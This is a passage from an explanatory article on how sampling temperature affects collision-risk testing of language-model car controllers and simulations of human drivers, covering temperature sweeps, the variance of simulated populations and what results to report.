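The merging study allows a rough check of one simple surrogate for collision risk, the average gap. Across the eight versions of Gemini's prompt, those that left larger average gaps tended to have fewer collisions, but the correlation was only about −0.3, so the average gap accounts for about a tenth of the variation in collision rates. An average is a crude surrogate, and the closest passes might predict collisions better.

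Road-safety researchers can compare crash rates forecast from near misses with crash records from the same roads. The check is easier for a simulated controller. Gemini crashed in a quarter of its trials, so a tester could set those crashes aside, fit the formula to the remaining near misses, and see whether it predicts a crash rate of about 25%. No one seems to have run this check for language-model drivers, and a fit that has not passed it is weak evidence about a rate of 1 in 10,000.

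### Is a high temperature an accelerated stress test?

Electronics engineers heat components to make them fail sooner, then calculate how long they would last at normal temperatures. Broadwater borrowed this idea, called accelerated testing, and used sampling temperature as one of the stresses. If controllers crash ten times as often at a high sampling temperature, a tester can compare two of them with far fewer trials.

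Engineers often use the Arrhenius equation, in which the logarithm of the failure rate falls linearly as 1 divided by the physical temperature rises. Sampling temperature, T, has a similar effect. For a single choice between a safe and an unsafe token, the logarithm of the odds of the unsafe one is also linear in 1/T. A tester could therefore measure the failure rate at T = 2 and T = 1.5 and extend the line to T = 1. If the unsafe choice is a slip with a probability of 0.001 at T = 1, this method gives exactly the right answer.

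The method fails for a controller that also misjudges some situations. The mixed controller from earlier, for example, misjudges 1% of situations and can slip in the other 99%.

| T | True rate of unsafe decisions | Forecast from T = 1.5 and T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.59% | measured |
| 1.5 | 1.55% | measured |
| 1 | 0.70% | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 0.69% | 0.0016% |

At T = 0.5 the forecast is more than 400 times too low. Most failures in the high-temperature runs are slips, so the line reflects how slips disappear as the temperature falls. Nearly all the failures at T = 0.5 come from misjudgements, which don't disappear at lower temperatures.

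A hot test can also rank controllers incorrectly. Of the three earlier controllers with the same rate at T = 1, the one that only slips is the worst at T = 1.5 and by far the best at T = 0.5. A company that used a hot test to choose which one to run at T = 0.5 would reject the safest controller. The ranking carries over only if the same mechanism causes the failures at both temperatures and temperature affects that mechanism in the same way in each controller.

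Electronics engineers have the same worry about heat tests, because an oven hot enough to melt solder will break every circuit board without showing which would last longest in normal use. The equivalent for a language model is a sampling temperature so high that the model stops writing usable plans. Broadwater used T = 1.0 only in a first test and went no higher than 0.8 when comparing models, to avoid drawing conclusions from a setting that was too random.

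Broadwater's results give little support to the idea that raising the temperature lets testers estimate rare failures from fewer runs. In the first test, failures became only 1.4 times as common as temperature rose, which would save a tester few runs. For the main test, Broadwater planned 100 replies per prompt at T = 0 and only 20 at T = 0.8, expecting more failures at the higher temperature, but failures did not become more common.

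Raising the sampling temperature is a safer way to find dangerous scenarios than to measure their collision risk. A tester can run many scenarios at T = 1.5, note which ones produce crashes, and then use most of the trials at the intended temperature on those scenarios. The tester still has to run some trials on the scenarios that looked safe at T = 1.5, because lowering the temperature can make a misjudgement more likely.

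## Which temperatures should be tested, and how should the results be reported?

The temperatures to test depend on the purpose of the simulation. An engineer with a finished product should test the setting it ships with and a few values on either side. Someone who uses a language model to imitate human drivers has to fit the temperature to human data, because no setting is known to be correct in advance. A general claim about how a model drives requires a full sweep, which would take about 6,600 trials per model for the merging task.

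### When one temperature is enough

The usual reasons for fixing the temperature are fair comparison and cost. Mohammad and colleagues compared eight prompts on two models, so testing six temperatures would have increased their 16 combinations to 96. They had already limited the cars to one query per second, partly to save money and energy.

T = 1 is a natural reference point. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, point out that sampling is unbiased only at T = 1 with the full vocabulary, because each token is then drawn with the probability the model assigns it. Other settings distort the model's distribution, though even the undistorted distribution need not be safe or resemble human driving.

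Other fixed temperatures tend to be based on judgement. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), which re-enacts the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents with language models as the operators, uses 0.7 for the operators to keep their behaviour varied and 0.2 for the models that evaluate them. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* uses a much lower temperature for its simulated travellers, 0.2, although the aim is also to keep some variety.

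Testing one temperature is enough if the conclusion is stated for that temperature. Researchers don't need to test others to claim that one prompt causes fewer crashes than another at T = 1.0, or to report a collision rate for a product whose temperature nobody can change.

### A margin around the deployed setting

For a deployed controller, most trials should run at the deployed temperature. A few more at nearby temperatures would show whether a small change affects the collision risk.

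A small change in temperature sometimes affects one measure much more than another. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested language models on small poker games at T = 0 and T = 0.2, with the same prompts and scoring. Measures of the models' beliefs hardly changed; for Qwen, one went from 0.250 to 0.252. But in one of the games, OLMo's score for play that ignores the state of the game fell from 1.00 to 0.00. The exact size of the change is uncertain because there were only ten seeds per setting. Still, a tester who had checked only the belief measures would have concluded that the two temperatures were interchangeable.

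An engineer whose controller ships at temperature 0.2 might run 1,100 trials at that setting and 300 each at 0 and 0.4. Testing the service's default temperature, often 1.0, also makes sense because some services silently ignore the requested value. If the default proves dangerous, the engineer has to verify before every release that the requested temperature takes effect.

### Temperature as a fitted parameter of simulated people

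When a language model simulates human drivers, there is no deployment temperature to match, so the temperature is a free parameter, like the thresholds that Siebinga and colleagues fitted in their conventional driver model.

Anthis and colleagues reviewed comparisons of language models with human subjects and found that three studies reported using different temperatures and only a few others mentioned temperature. One of those few argued that temperature isn't "meaningful" for comparisons with people, because the probabilities at T = 1 reflect only the model's confidence in its answer. Anthis and colleagues accept that these probabilities don't directly represent human diversity, but still recommend varying the temperature and choosing the value that best matches the human data. These positions are compatible, because a parameter can improve a fit without corresponding to anything in a person's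 mind. In that case, though, there is little reason to expect the fitted value to work in another task.

The most thorough attempt at such a fit comes from operations management, the study of decisions such as how much stock to order. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave language models the tasks from nine published experiments with human participants. The models often reproduced an experiment's main effect, but their answers clustered around a few values, while people's answers varied widely. For the large model Llama 70B, this difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the total mismatch in four of the nine experiments.

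They then ran a smaller model, Qwen-32B, at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0, with 16 truncation settings at each. Higher temperatures generally brought the model's distribution of answers closer to that of humans. Tuning temperature and truncation together reduced the mismatch by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment. They seem to have measured this improvement on the same human data they used for tuning, so some of it may not carry over to new participants.

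The best temperature also differed between tasks. In a contract-pricing experiment, Qwen-32B at T = 3.0 matched a model more than twice its size. In an auction experiment, it fell short at 3.0 and needed 3.5 or 4.0.

The match improved at high temperatures, but above about T = 1.5 the share of simulations that produced usable numbers often dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts at each answer and excluded any simulation that still failed, so the good match describes only the simulations that remained. That may be acceptable for order quantities, but in a driving simulation the excluded trials could be the ones that end in a collision.

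Other models barely respond to temperature. In a word-association test, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) sampled each model 100 times per cue word at T = 2. On average, 100 people gave 38.4 different first answers, Mistral gave 33.8, and Qwen, the largest model, gave only 2.6. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that a model's ratings stayed almost the same from T = 0 to T = 2. If nearly all the probability is on one answer, no reasonable temperature will spread it out.

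Raising the temperature can also make the match with human data worse. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), all three models' correlations between questionnaires moved further from the human ones as the temperature rose above the models' defaults.

Temperature changes the average as well as the spread, as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes for survey answers. In the three-token example from the start, if "brake" means slowing at 2.5 m/s² and "accelerate" means speeding up at the same rate, the average braking weakens from about 2.5 m/s² at T = 0.5 to 1.7 at T = 1.5. A temperature that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a more human spread of gaps might therefore move its average gap away from the volunteers' average.

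### Why random draws are not different drivers

Human behaviour varies for two reasons. The same person acts differently on different occasions, and people differ from one another. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) writes this as a sum:

total variance = average variance within a person + variance between people's averages

Repeated sampling from one model with one prompt is like asking one person the same question many times. It resembles the first term and can't show whether the simulation reproduces the second.

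The second term is often larger. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analysed surveys in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions on two occasions. Of the variance that remained after removing differences between questions, 61% came from stable differences between people, most of which were specific to a person's view on a particular question. The other 39% changed from one occasion to the next.

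Models' answers tend to vary too little even when the prompt describes the person being simulated. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) repeatedly asked GPT-5-mini the same questions with such descriptions. The variance of its answers was only 12% of the variance in human answers that the descriptions couldn't predict. The shortfall depends on the model. In *CogGym* (2026), sampling at T = 1.0 recovered 72% of human variability with GPT-5.2, 38% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% with Claude Opus.

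In a merge, the source of the variation can matter more than its size. Suppose drivers refuse to yield in 10% of all decisions, each driver makes five decisions before the merge point, and two cars crash only if neither driver ever yields. In one population, 10% of drivers never yield and the rest always do. Two drivers who never yield meet and crash in 1% of trials. In the other population, every driver has an independent 10% chance of refusing at each decision. A crash then requires all ten decisions to be refusals, which happens once in ten billion trials. The share of refusals is the same in both populations, so reporting it alone would hide this difference.

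Changing the temperature can't turn the second population into the first. The simulation needs drivers whose differences persist. In *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) give each simulated traveller a profile with an occupation, risk preference, travel purpose and degree of time pressure. Anthis and colleagues suggest sampling a person's general features with high diversity and the details with less, so that each simulated person stays consistent. In the merging task, each car could keep a timid, average or pushy profile for the whole trial, and the temperature would only have to account for the remaining variation.

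Written profiles are only a partial solution. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) measured how closely the structure of simulated answers to a personality test matched that of human answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A small Qwen model scored 0.28 without personality information, 0.46 to 0.50 with a written profile, and about 0.85 after training on human answers. Two random halves of the human sample scored 0.99 against each other.

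### Why the right spread can give the wrong crash rate

Matching the average and spread of the gaps exactly doesn't determine how often cars crash. As before, suppose a trial ends in a collision if the gap the cars are heading for is below zero. These three patterns of gaps all have an average of 4 m and a standard deviation of 2 m.

| Pattern of gaps | Collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| Half the trials at 2 m, half at 6 m | 0% |
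| A bell curve | 2.3% |
| 90% of trials at 4.67 m, 10% heading for −2 m | 10% |

The fit therefore has to include the collision rate as a separate target. The human rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 4.1%, so a fairly wide range of temperatures may fit. A model may also fail to match the human rate at any temperature, or may match it at two temperatures but drive quite differently at each.

A sensible procedure is to fit the temperature on some starting conditions and check the collision rate, gaps and order of merging on the others. If the simulated collisions happen in different conditions from the human ones, a match in the overall rate is probably a coincidence.

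### A sweep for the merging task

A full sweep could use temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. These cover greedy decoding, the common low settings, the original study's value and one value above it. Much higher temperatures would mostly test whether the model can still write a list of 20 numbers. With the original 11 starting conditions and 100 repetitions of each, the sweep would need 1,100 trials per temperature, or 6,600 per model.

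The software engineering study *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) used the first five of these temperatures, with 100 runs at each, to test how well language models judge written requirements. It used GPT-5.4 because newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic no longer allowed the temperature to vary while other settings stayed at their defaults. The same restriction rules out o3 for the merging sweep.

If each trial takes 20 calls, which is enough to include the road after the merge point, the sweep takes 132,000 calls. It would run for four to six days at the speed Qi and Guan estimated for their ring-road runs. If a reply averages 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the sweep would cost about $1,300 per model.

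If a temperature produced no collisions in its 1,100 trials, the upper bound on its collision rate would be about 0.27%. The sweep could also detect most differences as large as the one between collision rates of 2% and 4%, but not differences that are much smaller.

Truncation settings have to stay the same at every temperature. The simplest choice is no truncation, but a sweep for a product that uses top-p 0.95 should use that setting too.

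Repeating an identical trial at T = 0 adds little information, so *AgentCity* (2026), a simulated economy of AI agents, uses 0.1 instead. A better remedy here is to prepare 100 slightly different versions of each starting condition, for example by shifting the headway by up to 20 cm, and use the same 100 at every temperature. The T = 0 trials then differ from one another, and the analyst can count how many starting states crash at one temperature but not at another. Half the trials with a level start should still start exactly level, because even a tiny shift would give the two copies of the model different prompts and hide any failure to break a tie.

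Five prompt wordings with the same meaning could each be used for 20 of the 100 versions, without adding any runs. Every wording has to run at every temperature. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, tried two extra prompts and one extra temperature and found that its main patterns held. But it used the extra temperature only with the original prompt, so it couldn't detect a temperature effect that appears under one wording and not another.

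**Unusable replies.** *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) repeats its tests even at T = 0 and sorts the results into correct, erroneous and stuck. A temperature sweep in a driving simulation needs a similar split. Suppose that at T = 1.3, 200 of the 1,100 trials contain an unusable reply, and 60 of those 200 end in a crash, as do 18 of the other 900. The collision rate is 7.1% across all trials and 2.0% across trials without unusable replies. The report should give both rates, because the first describes the whole system, including its rule of falling back on the last valid plan, and the second is closer to the model's driving when its replies are valid.

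A pilot of ten trials per condition at each temperature, 660 in all, would take 13,200 calls. Half of the main sweep could then be split evenly among all 66 combinations, at 50 trials each, and the other half could go to those that had crashes or near misses in the pilot. The even half is necessary because ten trials without either are weak evidence of low risk. The final estimates should leave out the pilot trials, because a combination that avoided crashes by luck in the pilot would get fewer further trials to offset that luck, and its estimated risk would tend to be too low.

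If the conditions have different numbers of trials, the analyst has to calculate a crash rate for each condition and average the 11 rates. For example, if a quarter of the 400 trials in one condition end in a crash, and none of the 70 trials in each of the other ten do, pooling all the trials gives a rate of 9.1%. The average over conditions is 2.3%, which is correct if the conditions are equally common. The simple bound of 0.27% also assumes that each condition has the same number of trials.

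The analysis shouldn't assume that risk rises steadily with temperature. If the six rates were 4%, 2%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 4%, a straight line through them would be almost flat. A test for a trend would probably miss the variation, but a test for any difference among the six rates would detect it.

The sweep could get more information from each trial by recording the probability of the token that chooses between merging and yielding, if the service provides it. Sun and Zhang prove that averaging these probabilities gives the same answer as counting choices, with less noise. When they had models choose between brands of nappies, this cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 20 with GPT-4o and about six with the newer GPT-5.2. Their proof covers unbiased sampling, so in this sweep it applies directly only at T = 1.0. The method measures which agents intend to go first, not which ones crash,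 and it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed if the model's reasoning has already settled the choice.

### What to report

A report should give at least the collision rate for each temperature, with its interval. The invented results below show why readers need more than this. They include 1,100 trials at each temperature, 100 for each starting condition.

| | T = 0.3 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
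| Collision rate | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 95% interval | 2.1% to 4.2% | 0.6% to 1.8% | 1.3% to 3.0% |
| Highest rate in any starting condition | 30% | 3% | 5% |
| Passes closer than 1 m without a collision | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Both cars get through | 96% | 98% | 81% |
| Trials with an unusable reply | 0% | 1% | 18% |

Collision rates alone are not enough to judge whether T = 1.3 is safer than T = 0.3. The rate is lower at 1.3 partly because some cars have stopped, and the cars often fail to get through at all. Nearly all the crashes at 0.3 come from one starting condition, which an engineer might fix with a rule about who goes first. To measure how often cars fail to get through, each trial has to run until both cars have passed or time runs out, which the original study's trials did not do.

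A complete report would include:

- the collision rate at every temperature tested, including the unremarkable ones
- the number of trials and collisions for each starting condition and each prompt
- the worst temperature tested, with a fresh set of trials to confirm its rate
- near misses, with a definition of "near" chosen in advance
- progress, meaning how often and how quickly both cars get through
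- unusable replies, and what the software did with them
- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the truncation settings and the full prompts.

The temperature with the highest measured collision rate needs new trials because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually above the true rate. If the true collision rate were 2% at all six temperatures, the highest measured rate would typically be about 2.5%.

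Reporting the results for every temperature tested also removes the temptation to report only the most favorable one. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) generated simulated survey samples with 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, and prompt design that a researcher might plausibly have chosen. Someone who ran many of these combinations could publish only the one that gave the result they preferred.

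### How many configurations does a claim need?

Temperature is one of many choices that can change a simulation's result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a claim from such a simulation should be no stronger than the evidence that it holds under other reasonable configurations. Exploratory results need only modest checks, causal claims need more, and policy advice needs the most.

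Their main evidence comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. They wrote the same description of a player either as plain prose or as a bulleted list. Changing the format lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 percentage points. It had a similar effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, about half the effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost none on DeepSeek-V3.2.

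Their October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), reports that the change in format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents that followed fixed rules, and by 75 points when two copies of the model played each other. With DeepSeek, playing against a copy made the effect smaller. A merging test of one language-model car against scripted traffic could therefore greatly understate, or overstate, how much a setting matters when both cars use the model.

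The two papers also show that such checks can give unstable results. In a simulated social network run with GPT-5.2, the May paper found that showing agents more posts strengthened echo chambers, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the October paper, of these two factors, only activity frequency had a significant effect. Each comparison used about 30 runs per setting. The October paper paired its runs by random seed, which may explain some of the change, and the setups may have differed in other ways. Whatever the cause, a robustness check with too few runs can be as misleading as the original result.

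Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the phenomenon being simulated from changes to how the simulation is built. In the merging task, headway is part of the phenomenon, so collisions may well depend on it, while the wording of the prompt is part of the implementation. Temperature can be either. For a deployed controller, it is a property of the product, so a collision rate that changes with temperature applies to a narrower range of settings. For a model of human drivers, it is an implementation choice, since people have no sampling temperature, so a conclusion that reverses between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0 is about the software rather than about people.

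Before running the tests, the researcher has to state the claim and the standard it must meet. For the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro crashes more often than the volunteers, the standard might be that the interval for its crash rate stays above the human rate at every temperature and with every prompt.

Testing every combination of six temperatures, five prompts, three query intervals and three models would take almost six million calls, with 1,100 trials for each of the 270 combinations. That is feasible for a small open-weight model, since Zhang and colleagues made more than four million calls on their own hardware, but it would be expensive with a commercial reasoning model. Ye and colleagues say that researchers don't have to test everything, and should start with the choices most likely to affect the particular claim and list the ones they left untested. Their own experiments didn't vary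 temperature, although they include it among the settings to audit. For a claim about rare collisions, temperature should be among the first settings tested, because it directly controls how often the model does something unlikely.
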